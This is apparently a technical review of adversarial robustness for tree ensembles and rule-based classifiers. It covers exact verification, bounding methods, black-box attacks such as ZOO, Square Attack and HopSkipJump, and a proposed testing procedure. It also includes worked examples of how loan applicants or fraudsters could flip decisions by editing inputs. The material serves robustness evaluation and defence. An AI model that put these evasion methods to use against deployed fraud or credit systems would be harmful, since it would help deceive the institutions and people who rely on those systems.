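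Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that the problem is NP-hard, again using 3-SAT. They build one tree per clause. If there are 13 clauses, each tree outputs −13 when its clause fails and +1 otherwise. When every clause is true, the total is 13. When one fails, the total is at most 12 − 13 = −1. A positive score is possible only if all the clauses can be true together, so even asking whether any row at all gets the other answer is NP-complete. (A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and a proposed solution is quick to check.)

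Making the trees smaller doesn't always help. Calzavara and colleagues report that the hardness largely carries over to ensembles of stumps, which are trees with a single test, but *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) cites a fast exact method for boosted stumps. The results differ because the difficulty depends on how distance is measured. Each stump looks at one feature, so the total score is a sum of one part per feature. Under L∞, every feature has its own allowance, so the attacker can find the worst value for each part separately. Under L1, the features share a single allowance, and dividing it well resembles the knapsack problem, which is also NP-hard.

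The problem is manageable when there are few trees or few features. Chen and colleagues show that for K trees with n leaves each and d features, the time grows no faster than the smaller of nᴷ and (2Kn)ᵈ. With 100 trees of 16 leaves and three features, (2Kn)ᵈ is about 33 billion, which is large but feasible, while with 20 features it is about 10⁷⁰.

### Exact answers from an integer program

To get exact answers anyway, Kantchelian and colleagues use a general-purpose solver. They write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some unknowns must be 0 or 1 and every constraint applies to a weighted sum of the unknowns. Each threshold gets an unknown p, which is 1 if the edited feature lies below that threshold. Each leaf gets an unknown l, which is 1 if the edited row reaches that leaf. The constraints are as follows.

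- Thresholds on the same feature must agree. An income below 0.40 is also below 0.50, so p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … in rising order of threshold.
- In each tree, the l's add up to 1, and the chosen leaf must match the p's on the path to it.
- If the original score was negative, the new one must not be, so Σ vᵢlᵢ ≥ 0, where vᵢ is the value stored in leaf i.

The solver then minimises the distance. Moving a feature between two neighbouring thresholds doesn't change the model's output, so in the best solution each feature either stays where it is or moves to the edge of another interval. A feature with K thresholds therefore has only K + 1 possible distances, which can be expressed as a weighted sum of the p's. This works for L0, L1 and L2, while L∞ needs one extra unknown. Users can add constraints, for example that exactly one of the housing columns equals 1, which excludes the applicant who was 70% "rent"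 and 30% "own".

The researchers tested the program on telling handwritten 2s from 6s, using 100 images that every model classified correctly. They compared an ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees and a random forest of 80 trees with linear classifiers, a neural network, a combination of linear classifiers and a support vector machine with a curved boundary. The tree ensembles were among the most accurate, with error rates of 0.25% and 0.20% against 1.5% for the linear models. They were also the easiest to flip under all four distances, and tiny L1 or L2 changes were enough to flip them.

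The comparison may slightly favor the neural network and the support vector machine, because the researchers could only run attacks on them, and an attack can miss the smallest change that flips a model. But the trees were also less robust than the linear classifiers and their combination, for which the researchers had exact results. The test is weaker evidence about tables than about images, since a digit has 784 pixels and an attacker can change all of them freely.

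Finding the exact smallest change can take a long time. The solver was still running after a day on one version of the boosted model retrained on attacked digits.

### Lower bounds from overlapping boxes

A bank often doesn't need to know the exact minimal perturbation. If it can prove that no edit of up to 0.02 flips a decision, it has verified the decision for that budget, and 0.02 is a lower bound on the minimal perturbation. If an attack then flips the same decision with an edit of size 0.05, the minimal perturbation is at most 0.05, but its exact value between the two bounds is still unknown.

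Chen and colleagues compute lower bounds with a graph. Each point is a leaf that the attacker can reach within the budget, and a line joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a group overlaps, all of them share a common region. This is because each box covers a range on each feature, and the range that starts last overlaps all the others, so they all contain the value where it starts. A possible combination of leaves is therefore a clique with one point from each tree, where a clique is a group of points in which a line joins every pair.

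Listing all the cliques would take too long for a large ensemble, so the method merges a few trees at a time. Without merging, the program adds up the worst reachable leaf of each of the three voting trees, −1, −1 and +1. The total is −1, so it can't rule out a flip. Merging the trees with thresholds at 10 and 12 leaves three possible pairs of leaves, (−1, +1), (+1, +1) and (+1, −1), and the lowest sum is 0. The remaining tree adds +1, so the total is at least 1, which proves that no flip exists.

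Merging everything would give the exact answer, while stopping earlier gives a valid bound that may be too conservative. The program checks ten budgets in turn, raising the budget after a proof and lowering it after a failure, and reports the largest one it verified. The same approach gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. On handwritten digits with an L∞ budget of 0.2, Chen and colleagues proved that a boosted model trained to resist attacks had a robust accuracy of at least 78%. Each digit took 12.6 seconds, compared with about ten minutes for the integer program.

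### Searching from both sides

Merging has a practical weakness. Each round is much more expensive than the last, so the program often stalls after a few rounds with nothing better to report. Veritas, a tool by Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, takes smaller steps. It looks for the highest score that an attacker could reach within the budget, starting from a row with a negative score. It picks leaves one tree at a time and ranks each unfinished choice by

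f = g + h,

where g is the total of the leaves it has picked, and h adds the highest value still possible in each remaining tree, counting only leaves that overlap all the earlier picks. Since h can be too high but never too low, the first complete choice to reach the top of the ranking is the true maximum.

If the program runs out of time, the best f is still an upper limit on the score. When that limit is below zero, no flip exists within the budget. To find actual flips quickly, Veritas also runs the search with h multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, which favours nearly complete choices. These results may not be the best possible, but each one corresponds to a real row. Veritas can therefore bound the smallest change that flips the model from both sides, and the answer is exact when the bounds meet.

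Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with the clique method on digits, using an ensemble with 50 trees per digit and ten seconds per calculation. Veritas always produced a tighter limit on the score. This gave a better lower bound on the distance in 15.5% of the searches and the same bound in the rest. Veritas also proved that its distance was the true minimum in 99% of the searches. In 59% of the calculations, it matched the clique method's best limit more than 1,000 times faster.

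The task is much harder when there is no original row to stay close to, because every leaf of every tree is then reachable. On randomly generated problems of this kind, Veritas found the exact answer three to five times as often as the clique method but still left many unsolved.

### Upper bounds from a leaf-by-leaf attack

Zhang and colleagues skip proofs and search as fast as possible for small changes that flip the model's prediction. Their leaf-tuple attack represents a row as the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree.

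1. Find some row with the wrong answer by adding random noise, and move it towards the original as far as the wrong answer allows.
2. List every possible combination that differs from the current one in a single tree's leaf.
3. Among those that still give the wrong answer, move to the one closest to the original row.
4. Stop when no such move shortens the distance.

Changing a leaf can move several features at once, so the attack can continue where changing one feature at a time would stall. To save work, it considers only the trees whose boxes stop the row from getting closer to the original. On digits with 400 relevant trees, it checked about 368 combinations per step and took about 159 steps. It can still stop too early, so its result is an upper bound on the smallest change. The attack needs access to the trees, but in nearly every test it flipped the model with a smaller change than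 the black-box attacks did.

Zhang and colleagues attacked boosted models trained by Chen and colleagues, so both kinds of bound can be compared with the exact L∞ distance. Each percentage in the table compares a method's average distance with the exact average for the same rows. Times are per row, and those for the exact program come from Chen and colleagues.

| Dataset | Trees | Clique method (lower bound) | Leaf-tuple attack (upper bound) | Exact program |
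|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 99%, 0.001 s | 106%, 0.001 s | 0.012 s |
| Diabetes | 20 | 86%, 0.018 s | 105%, 0.002 s | 0.061 s |
| Web spam | 100 | 66%, 0.4 s | 125%, 0.05 s | 47 s |
| Digits | 200 per class | 100%, 5.1 s | 207%, 0.24 s | 6 min |
| Particle physics | 300 | 79%, 1.3 s | 100%, 0.04 s | 68 min |

For small ensembles, the exact program is fast enough to make bounds unnecessary. For the largest one, the two quick methods together take under two seconds and place the average minimal perturbation between about 79% and 100% of its exact value. On digits, the attack overstates the minimal perturbation by a factor of two, so using it alone would make the model look twice as robust as it is. The attack came much closer on random forests, matching the exact L2 distance to the precision reported for digits and web spam.

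The distances are small. The web spam model classifies 99.2% of pages correctly, but on average, changes of at most 0.00076 per feature, on a scale from 0 to 1, are enough to flip its answer.

### Counting how much of the input space is sensitive

All of these methods start from one row, so a bank could verify every past applicant and still know little about the next one. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, May 2026) presented XCount, which estimates how many parts of the whole input space contain inputs where a flip is possible.

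The thresholds of an ensemble divide the input space into regions in which the score is constant. The user chooses which features may vary, how many thresholds an edit may cross, and how large a difference in score matters. A region is sensitive if another region within those limits has a score that differs by more than the chosen amount. The bank's original rules have three thresholds, which create 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 regions. If only debt may vary, two of the eight are sensitive. Both have sufficient income and few late payments, and they lie on opposite sides of the debt limit. If no region were sensitive, the rules would be globally robust to the allowed edits, because the regions cover every possible applicant.

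Real ensembles have too many regions to list. With 20 features and five thresholds on each, there are 6²⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion. XCount splits the task by working on one pair of settings at a time for the features that may vary, such as a debt just below a threshold and one just above it. For each pair, it removes the branches that the settings rule out and stores the difference between the two scores in a decision diagram, a compact graph that makes counting easy. The same region can turn up in several pairs, so XCount keeps a random sample of the regions found so far, removes duplicates and scales up the result to estimate the total. In the experiments, the estimate had to be within 10% of the true count with a probability of at least 90%.

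Naik and colleagues tested XCount on 3,194 problems from ten datasets, using ensembles of 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. With a limit of 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory per problem, XCount solved 1,552, while the best general-purpose counting program solved 721. XCount solved fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds, and the largest model had 4,597. Many ensembles in everyday use are therefore still too big for it.

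In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on the Adult income data with increasing penalties on extra splits. The number of sensitive regions fell as the penalty rose, while accuracy hardly changed. Some of the sensitivity must therefore have come from splits the models didn't need.

The count can be a misleading measure of risk because it treats all regions alike, however many applicants fall in each. If 70% of the bank's applicants have sufficient income and few late payments, then 70% are in the two sensitive regions, even though those are only a quarter of all regions. Naik and colleagues imagine a regulator who allows a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. Such a limit would protect few people if most applicants fell within that 1%. XCount also measures an edit by the thresholds it crosses, so a rise in debt from 0.05 to 0.61 counts the same as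 a rise from 0.60 to 0.61.

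## Why some attack tests overstate the robustness of rules and trees

Many tree ensembles are too large for exact methods, so testers usually attack them and count how often the attack succeeds. A successful attack proves that a flip exists, but an attack can also fail when an edit within the budget would change the answer. The test then counts that input as robust, which inflates the reported robust accuracy. Such misses are common with rules and trees because many attacks rely on a slope that these models don't have.

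### Flat scores and gradient masking

FGSM returned the bank's applicant unchanged because a rule's gradient is zero between thresholds. Estimating the gradient from tiny steps usually gives zero too. For an applicant with a debt of 0.63, an attack might compare the answers at 0.6299 and 0.6301. Both are "decline", so the estimated gradient is zero. The estimate differs from zero only for debts within 0.0001 of the limit. If debts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that is one applicant in 5,000.

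An ensemble has more thresholds, but its score also changes in steps. If its trees had 50 evenly spaced thresholds on debt, the points 0.0001 above and below an input's debt value would fall on opposite sides of a threshold about 1% of the time.

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients give an attacker little help in finding adversarial examples, even though such examples exist nearby. Some neural network designers masked gradients on purpose as a defence, but stronger attacks then broke several of these defences. A decision tree masks its gradient without anyone intending it.

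### How ZOO, Square Attack and HopSkipJump search

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, presented a black-box attack on image networks that needs the model's class scores. It picks features at random and estimates the slope for each one from two queries:

slope ≈ (L(x + heⱼ) − L(x − heⱼ)) / 2h, with h = 0.0001.

Here L is low when the model ranks a wrong answer first and the edit is small, and eⱼ means that only feature j changes. ZOO then moves the feature in the direction that lowers L. On image networks it did about as well as C&W, which uses the gradient directly. The ZOO paper suggests that the method could in principle attack other kinds of classifier, but the convergence proofs for such methods assume a smooth function, and a tree's score isn't smooth.

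Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) warned in *Square Attack* that gradient masking also affects black-box attacks that estimate slopes. Their attack also needs class scores, but it makes large random changes instead of estimating slopes. It starts with random changes of +ε or −ε. At each step it picks a group of features (a square of neighbouring pixels in an image), sets the group to one end of its allowed range, and keeps the change if the score moves towards a wrong answer. The groups shrink as the search goes on.

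With a budget of 0.05, this attack would set the applicant's debt of 0.63 to either 0.58 or 0.68. Half of the random starts would therefore get the applicant the loan, while ZOO would get no signal to move the debt from 0.63.

Square Attack also has weaknesses against rules. An applicant at (0.70, 0.30, 0.35) needs less debt, more income and fewer late payments all at once. With a budget of 0.11, only one of the eight combinations of increases and decreases works, and the model returns the same "decline" whether two of the three changes are in the right direction or none are. If 20 features had to change together, there would be about a million combinations to search. An ensemble's score often shows partial progress, because some trees switch before others. Large jumps can also skip over a narrow box. If a rule approved only debts between 0.55 and 0.60, an attack starting at 0.63 with a budget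 of 0.10 would try 0.53 and 0.73 and miss.

HopSkipJump needs only labels, which is all that most loan applicants see. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, start from any row with a wrong answer, which the attacker can find by adding random noise. The attack then repeats three steps:

1. Search between that row and the original, halving the gap each time, until it reaches the decision boundary.
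2. Try small random changes there, and average their directions, counting those that give the right answer in reverse.
3. Step in the average direction, away from the boundary, and go back to step 1.

This works at a threshold even though the rule has no slope. At a debt of 0.60, small changes that raise debt lead to refusal and the others lead to approval, so the average direction points towards less debt.

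But HopSkipJump can stop at a boundary point that isn't the nearest one. Its convergence proof assumes a smooth score and guarantees only a point where small moves along the boundary no longer reduce the distance. Suppose the bank again has a second route to approval for debts of at most 0.48. If the attack on the applicant at (0.70, 0.30, 0.35) starts from someone who qualifies only by that route, it can stop at a debt of 0.48, an L2 distance of 0.22. The original route is just over 0.15 away, so the attack would overstate the minimal perturbation by almost half.

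### The same models under three attacks

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) ran all three attacks on random forests and XGBoost models trained on four security datasets. One contains phishing web addresses, with 48 features. The other three contain network traffic: UNSW-NB15 (43 features), NF-ToN-IoT (10), and HIKARI-2021 (83), which covers encrypted connections. The L∞ budget ranged from 0 to 0.30 standard deviations. If the debts of a bank's applicants had a standard deviation of 10,000 euros, the largest budget would let an attack change a debt by up to 3,000 euros.

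They summarised each test in a Robustness Index, the average accuracy over the range of budgets:

RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ accuracy(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max.

They estimated the integral from ten budgets, including zero. A model whose accuracy fell in a straight line from 98% without an attack to 0% at the largest budget would have an index of 0.49.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy, no attack | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
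|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
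| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

On the phishing dataset, XGBoost's index under ZOO is almost equal to its accuracy without an attack. A tester who used only ZOO would therefore call the model almost perfectly robust, but its index under Square Attack is 0.362. Testing with ZOO also ranks the models wrongly. XGBoost appears more robust than the random forest on all four datasets under ZOO, but it is less robust on three of them under Square Attack.

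ZOO remained a weak attack even with more features or steps. When Rajhans and Khawarey increased the share of phishing features for which it estimated slopes from 12% to 100%, XGBoost's index stayed at 0.970. In a separate test, they raised the number of steps from 20 to 200, and the index stayed at 0.920. On UNSW-NB15, using more features lowered the index from 0.964 to 0.852, still far above the 0.299 under Square Attack.

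ZOO did better against the random forests, which Rajhans and Khawarey attribute to smoother boundaries. A forest's score is flat between thresholds too, so "smoother" can only mean smaller and more frequent steps. That is plausible here, since the forests' trees were deeper than XGBoost's (up to 12 levels against 6 on phishing and UNSW-NB15). The lowest index for a forest under ZOO, 0.654, comes from the dataset with 83 features, which counts against their suggestion that ZOO works better with fewer features. They base that suggestion on the forest's index of 0.679 on the dataset with 10.

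Testing with a weak attack can make a useful defence look harmful. When the researchers retrained XGBoost on phishing rows edited by Square Attack, its index rose from 0.372 to 0.755 under that attack but fell from 0.977 to 0.928 under ZOO, the weaker attack.

The study also measured how the edits changed SHAP values, which explain a prediction by dividing it among the features. ZOO's edits shifted XGBoost's explanations even where the prediction stayed the same, so a security analyst could get a correct prediction with a misleading explanation. On a stability scale from 0 to 1, XGBoost's explanations scored below the forest's on all four datasets under ZOO (0.111 against 0.287 on phishing). However, the score compares each model's shifts with its own largest shift, so a model can score better even when its explanations move further. This happened on HIKARI-2021 under Square Attack, where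 XGBoost scored better than the forest although its explanations moved about ten times as far.

### How far to trust these figures

Each index in the table comes from a single run on 300 test rows, or 120 for HopSkipJump. For an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 300 rows and 9 with 120. The difference between the forest's 0.793 and 0.805 on phishing could therefore be due to chance. XGBoost's gap between ZOO and Square Attack is much too large to be chance. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the gap averaged between 0.53 and 0.58 on every dataset, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035.

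Square Attack had 150 queries per row, while ZOO had 20 × (number of features + 1) for each budget. That is 980 on the phishing dataset, so a shortage of queries can't explain why ZOO did worse than Square Attack.

HopSkipJump may have done badly because it had too few queries, though. It ran for only eight rounds and tried 20 random changes in each. Even at a perfectly flat boundary, an average of 20 random directions would typically be about 40 degrees off the best direction with 10 features and about 70 degrees off with 83. That fits the results on NF-ToN-IoT, where HopSkipJump came close to Square Attack, and on HIKARI-2021, where it lagged well behind on XGBoost. A shortage of queries doesn't explain why the two attacks nearly tied on the phishing forest, which has 48 features.

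A larger problem is that none of the attacks had to produce a row that could occur in real data. Rajhans and Khawarey describe the phishing features as having two or three possible values. For a yes-or-no feature stored as 0 or 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the largest permitted edit is 0.15. That turns a 0 into 0.15, a value no web address could have. Some features, such as percentages, take more values, but if every phishing feature were like this, no permitted edit would be feasible and XGBoost's true index would equal its accuracy of 0.981. In UNSW-NB15, the network protocol is stored as a whole-number code, and a value between two codes doesn't correspond to any protocol.

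Square Attack's low figures therefore show that XGBoost's thresholds lie close to the data, but they don't measure how many phishers or intruders could cross them. The tests understate robustness by allowing impossible edits and overstate it by allowing too few queries, so the figures are neither an upper nor a lower bound on realistic robustness.

### Fitting the attack to the model

An attacker who knows how a model reaches its answer can replace the hard choice with a soft one and follow the slope of that. Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, did this for a classifier that learns boxes. In Fuzzy ARTMAP each box, or category, belongs to one class, and a new input gets the class of the box that fits it best. With d features scaled from 0 to 1, the fit is

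T = (d − size of the box once stretched to include the input) / (α + d − size of the box),

where size means the sum of the side lengths and α is a small constant, 0.001 in the experiments. Only the winning box counts, so the answer gives no sign that another box is catching up.

The attack converts each box's fit T into a share proportional to e^(T/τ), then adds up the shares for each class. Suppose the best box for "decline" has a fit of 0.97, the best for "approve" has 0.95, and no other box matters. With τ = 0.01, the shares are 88% and 12%. An edit that narrows the gap between the fits to 0.01 changes the shares to 73% and 27%. The answer is still "decline", but the change in shares gives PGD a slope to follow. The model stays the same, and the attack succeeds only if the model's actual answer changes.

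Cairns and colleagues tested this on images of digits, clothing and letters, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.35. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 correctly classified images that each attack flipped. The transferred attacks computed their edits on an ordinary image network.

| Attack | USPS digits | MNIST digits | Clothing | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the boxes | 100 | 89 | 100 | 96 |
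| Transferred | 97 | 18 | 41 | 12 |
| Transferred, from a network trained to help transfer | 98 | 19 | 84 | 26 |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 64 | 28 | 61 | 80 |

A tester who used only the plain transferred attack on the MNIST digits would have concluded that 82% of these images were safe, but the fitted attack failed on only 11%. Square Attack was the strongest of the three attacks on trees but the weakest here on the USPS digits.

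Whether a defence appeared to help also depended on the attack used to test it. As a defence, the researchers trained a model on images that they had attacked once, using an earlier version of the same model. On the USPS digits, average accuracy across the budgets rose from 48.4% to 63.8% under transferred attacks but fell from 21.7% to 12.6% under the fitted attack. They explain that the boxes kept changing during training, so the attacked images no longer matched the final model's weak points.

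A tester could soften the bank's rules in the same way by replacing "debt > 0.60" with σ((debt − 0.60)/τ), the S-shaped curve from neural networks. With τ = 0.01, the curve's value at a debt of 0.63 is 0.95 and its slope is about 4.5, which is steep enough for PGD. With τ = 0.001, the slope there is practically zero again. The choice of τ also mattered for Fuzzy ARTMAP. On the USPS digits with a budget of 0.20, raising τ from 0.01 to 0.10 cut the attack's success rate from 94% to 54%, because the shares then reflected the leading boxes less closely. Even an attack fitted to the model can therefore miss flips. These results also come from images with hundreds of freely editable pixels, so they are weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed on a table.

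### Stronger attacks and borrowed edits

Single decision trees have looked robust for similar reasons. *Boundary on the Table* reports that a black-box attack by Agarwal and Ratha (2021) flipped only 32% of a decision tree's answers on credit card applications, the lowest rate among nine models. The other rates ranged from 55% to 86%. The newer attack flipped 95.7% of a decision tree's answers on the same task.

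The newer attack searches using only the model's predicted labels. It ranks the features by their SHAP values, makes random valid changes until the prediction flips, and then uses binary search between the original and changed inputs to find the decision boundary. Next, it moves one feature at a time back towards its original value while the prediction stays wrong. Changed values must stay within each feature's allowed range, and integer and categorical features must keep valid values.

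The two success rates come from different trees, and the result tables in *Boundary on the Table* don't give the size of the edits. Without a limit on size, an attack can change the output of any model that gives more than one answer. The paper also counts iterations instead of queries, so it is unclear how many queries the attack needs to rank the features. The paper is good evidence that the 32% reflected the older attack as well as the tree, but it doesn't measure how robust the tree is.

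Input changes designed to fool one model sometimes fool a second model more often than a direct attack on the second model does. *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks* (Scholten, 2026) tested TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, on 142 breast cancer records, allowing changes of up to 0.25 standard deviations. PGD flipped 12 records when it attacked TabPFN directly and 49 when it attacked a linear support vector machine. But 92% of the changes that fooled the support vector machine also fooled TabPFN, flipping about 45 records, nearly four times as many as the direct attack. On four further datasets, the pattern was clear for spam emails and mixed or weak for the others.

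TabPFN isn't a rule-based model and does have gradients, but they were a poor guide for PGD. Edits transferred from another model were a better test for TabPFN, but usually a much worse one for Fuzzy ARTMAP. A tester can't know in advance which kind of attack will work best, so needs to try several.

An attack's measured strength also depends on the software library used to run it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks on nine image networks under the same query limit. It rated each attack by how close it came to the best results achieved by any attack at each perturbation budget. One attack, APGD, scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. The same method can be used to compare attacks on trees, but the ranking doesn't carry over because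 the study tested only attacks that use gradients.

### A test procedure for rule-based models

1. **Calculate the answer where possible.** Single trees, short rule sets and small ensembles don't need attacks. For larger models, a verification program can still prove that some rows are safe.

2. **Decide which edits are feasible before attacking.** The tester fixes the scale and the distance measure, and applies the limits on realistic edits during the attack, not afterwards.

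3. **Use several kinds of attack.** At least one should read the thresholds, as the leaf-tuple attack does. Others should make large jumps using scores, search with labels alone, and borrow edits from a different model. They should all attack the same rows, with equal numbers of queries where they use queries. Random noise gives a baseline. It also helps to try each attack on a small tree first, because the exact answer there shows how much the attack misses.

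4. **Combine the results row by row.** A row is vulnerable if any attack flips it. Suppose one attack flips 40 of 100 correctly classified rows, another flips 30, and 10 rows are in both groups. Together they flip 60, so at most 40% of the rows are robust, although the better attack alone would suggest 60%.

5. **Report accuracy at every budget, including zero.** An average such as the Robustness Index can hide a collapse. Under Square Attack, the random forest on UNSW-NB15 was almost always wrong at budgets above 0.167, which its index of 0.184 doesn't reveal.

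6. **Check that larger budgets never do less damage.** Every edit within a budget of 0.05 is also within 0.10. If an attack leaves 60% accuracy at 0.05 and 70% at 0.10, it has missed flips at 0.10, where the true figure is at most 60%. Scholten saw PGD's success rate fall in this way on one synthetic dataset. If every feature may take any value in its range, an attack with an unlimited budget should flip every row, because it can turn any row into one that gets a different answer.

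Cairns and colleagues use similar checks for gradient masking. They require FGSM to succeed at least sometimes, PGD to do at least as well as FGSM, and attacks with full knowledge to do at least as well as transferred attacks. Rajhans and Khawarey's results for a neural network fail the PGD check. On UNSW-NB15, the network's index was 0.733 under PGD and 0.692 under FGSM, so PGD did less damage even though it should be the stronger attack. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, which can move a feature by at most 0.10, a third of the largest budget, while FGSM uses the whole budget. With steps of 0.10, PGD became the stronger attack.

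Cairns and colleagues also expect accuracy to fall smoothly as the allowed input change grows. That is too strict for rules on whole numbers, since a count of late payments can't change until the attack is allowed to change it by at least one.

When a model is too large for its robust accuracy to be computed exactly, proofs and attacks can still give a range. If a program proves that 55% of test rows are correctly classified and safe at a budget of 0.05, and attacks at that budget leave 70% correctly classified, the robust accuracy is between 55% and 70%.

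## Whether rule-based models are more robust

A fair comparison between rule-based models and others would use the same rows, the same distance measure and an attack suited to each model. Few studies do all three, so the claim that rule-based models are harder to flip still rests partly on argument rather than experiments.

### Why rules might resist

People who expect readable models to be robust often base this on the features the models use. In *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, Pan and Zhang (2021) trained image networks one layer at a time, with a person selecting the meaningful features at each layer, such as a horizontal line or the colour red. They expected these networks to resist attacks better because earlier research had found that interpretability and robustness tend to improve together. They report that their experiments confirmed this.

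The reasoning makes sense for images. An attacker who changes every pixel slightly can reverse a faint pattern that nobody sees, but will struggle to turn a horizontal line into a vertical one. In a table of loan applicants, every column already means something to people, yet an attacker can edit it directly, for example by writing a debt of 31,500 euros as 30,000. A column's robustness depends on how many applicants lie close to the threshold. If 1% of applicants have debts between 0.57 and 0.63, edits of up to 0.03 can push at most 1% across the bank's debt limit. If 20% do, the limit is a weak point even though people understand it easily.

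Most small changes also have no effect on a rule's output, but this alone doesn't make rules more robust than a linear score. Someone with a debt of 0.30 can borrow another 0.20 without affecting the rules' decision, whereas every extra euro of debt changes a linear score. A change in the score affects the decision only if the score crosses the cut-off, so the robustness of both models depends on the distance to the decision boundary. Both the bank's rules and the linear score from the start of the report (2 × income − 2 × debt − late payments, with approval at −0.20 or above) approve both applicants. The table gives the smallest L∞ change that would make each model reject each applicant.

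| Debt, income, late payments | Rules | Linear score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59, 0.95, 0.00 | just over 0.01 | just over 0.184 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.10 | just over 0 |

The first applicant has an excellent income and no late payments, but under the rules neither offsets debt above 0.60. The second applicant is average on everything, and so is well within the limits of every rule but exactly at the score's cut-off. The applicants whose decisions a small change can flip therefore differ between the two models.

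Rules have one advantage under L∞. Small edits to many columns add up in a linear score, as they did in the fraud model with 20 features, but they don't add up across separate conditions. If an approved applicant clears each of 20 conditions by 0.11, no set of edits of up to 0.10 each can break any of them. But the applicant has to clear all 20. If each condition has an independent 5% chance of being within the attacker's reach, the chance that at least one is within reach is 64%.

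A short rule list uses few columns, so an attacker has few figures to change and the bank has few to verify. But a single false figure can then decide the case. When two columns carry nearly the same information, such as total debt and monthly repayments, a learning program that penalises extra conditions will usually keep only one. If the figure in that column is false, the model has no related figure to offset it.

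Adding conditions to a rule makes it harder to trigger but easier to evade, because the rule applies only when every condition is met. Extra conditions in a loan-approval rule stop more applicants who lie, but in a fraud-detection rule they give fraudsters more ways to avoid being flagged.

Readability should also help people catch mistakes. They would immediately notice a rule that approved people for having many late payments, but the same mistake could stay hidden in a network's weights. Reading the rules doesn't reveal an evasion attack, because the attack falsifies the input row and leaves the model unchanged. However, a bank that knows the threshold can look for false reports near it. If 40 people report debts between 0.59 and 0.60 and only five report debts between 0.60 and 0.61, some of the 40 are probably lying.

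### A proof that short rule lists are fragile

Hsu and colleagues proved that a short rule list over yes-or-no features must lose accuracy when an attacker can reverse a few answers. Call the two classes 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that

- each condition joins at most l yes-or-no tests with AND;
- each rule predicts the class that most of its training rows belong to;
- the first rule predicts 0, which loses nothing because the classes can swap names;
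- rule number I is the first to predict 1, and at least one possible input gets its answer from that rule.

The attacker may reverse up to l + I − 1 features in each row, or just one feature if l = 1. The error rate then rises by at least

(n₊ − n̄₊) / n,

where n is the number of rows, n₊ is the number in class 1, and n̄₊ is the number of class 1 rows that one of the rules before I already decides.

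The proof concerns the rows that get past those early rules. For a row in class 1, the attacker changes the answer to 0 by making the first rule's condition true, which takes at most l reversals. For a row in class 0, the attacker makes rule I's condition true, again with at most l reversals, and then makes at most one reversal for each of the I − 1 earlier rules to keep that rule from applying. These changes never conflict, because the attacker can copy all the values from the input known to reach rule I. When each rule has a single test, one reversal is enough, because the row has already failed the earlier rules and continues to fail them.

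Suppose a bank uses two yes-or-no features and this list:

```
IF missed a payment THEN decline
ELSE IF has savings THEN approve
ELSE decline
```

It applies the list to 100 past borrowers.

| Deciding rule | Answer | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | decline | 26 | 4 |
| Has savings | approve | 5 | 45 |
| Neither | decline | 14 | 6 |

The rule list classifies 26 + 45 + 14 = 85 of the 100 rows correctly. Class 1 means "repaid", so n₊ = 55 and n̄₊ = 4. Each rule has one test, so the attacker needs only one reversal per row. By the theorem, accuracy falls by at least 51 percentage points, from 85% to 34% or less.

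Counting row by row gives an even lower accuracy. The attacker adds a missed payment to the records of the 51 repayers who got past the first rule, so the bank declines them all. The attacker also adds savings to the records of the 14 defaulters in the last row, so the bank approves them. The list had already wrongly approved the five defaulters with savings, so it is now wrong about all 70 people who got past the first rule. It is also wrong about the four repayers with a missed payment. Only the 26 defaulters with a missed payment can still be classified correctly. If ten of them have savings, removing the missed payment gets those ten approved too, and accuracy drops to 16%.

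But most of these edits, such as inventing a missed payment, would hurt the applicant's chance of getting a loan. If applicants edit only their own forms, the harmful flips come from the 14 defaulters without savings and the ten who hide a missed payment. Accuracy then falls from 85% to 61%, a serious drop but much smaller than the theorem's worst case.

In fraud detection, the edits counted in the theorem are the ones attackers want to make. Suppose that ten of 1,000 payments are fraudulent (class 1) and that the first rule lets through any payment from a known device, including two of the fraudulent ones. The guaranteed rise in the error rate is only (10 − 2)/1,000, or 0.8 percentage points. Hsu and colleagues conclude that a rule list can have a low robust error only if it has a low ordinary error and the classes are very uneven. In this example, the error rate stays low only because fraud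 is rare. All eight remaining fraudsters can evade detection by making their payments look as if they came from a known device.

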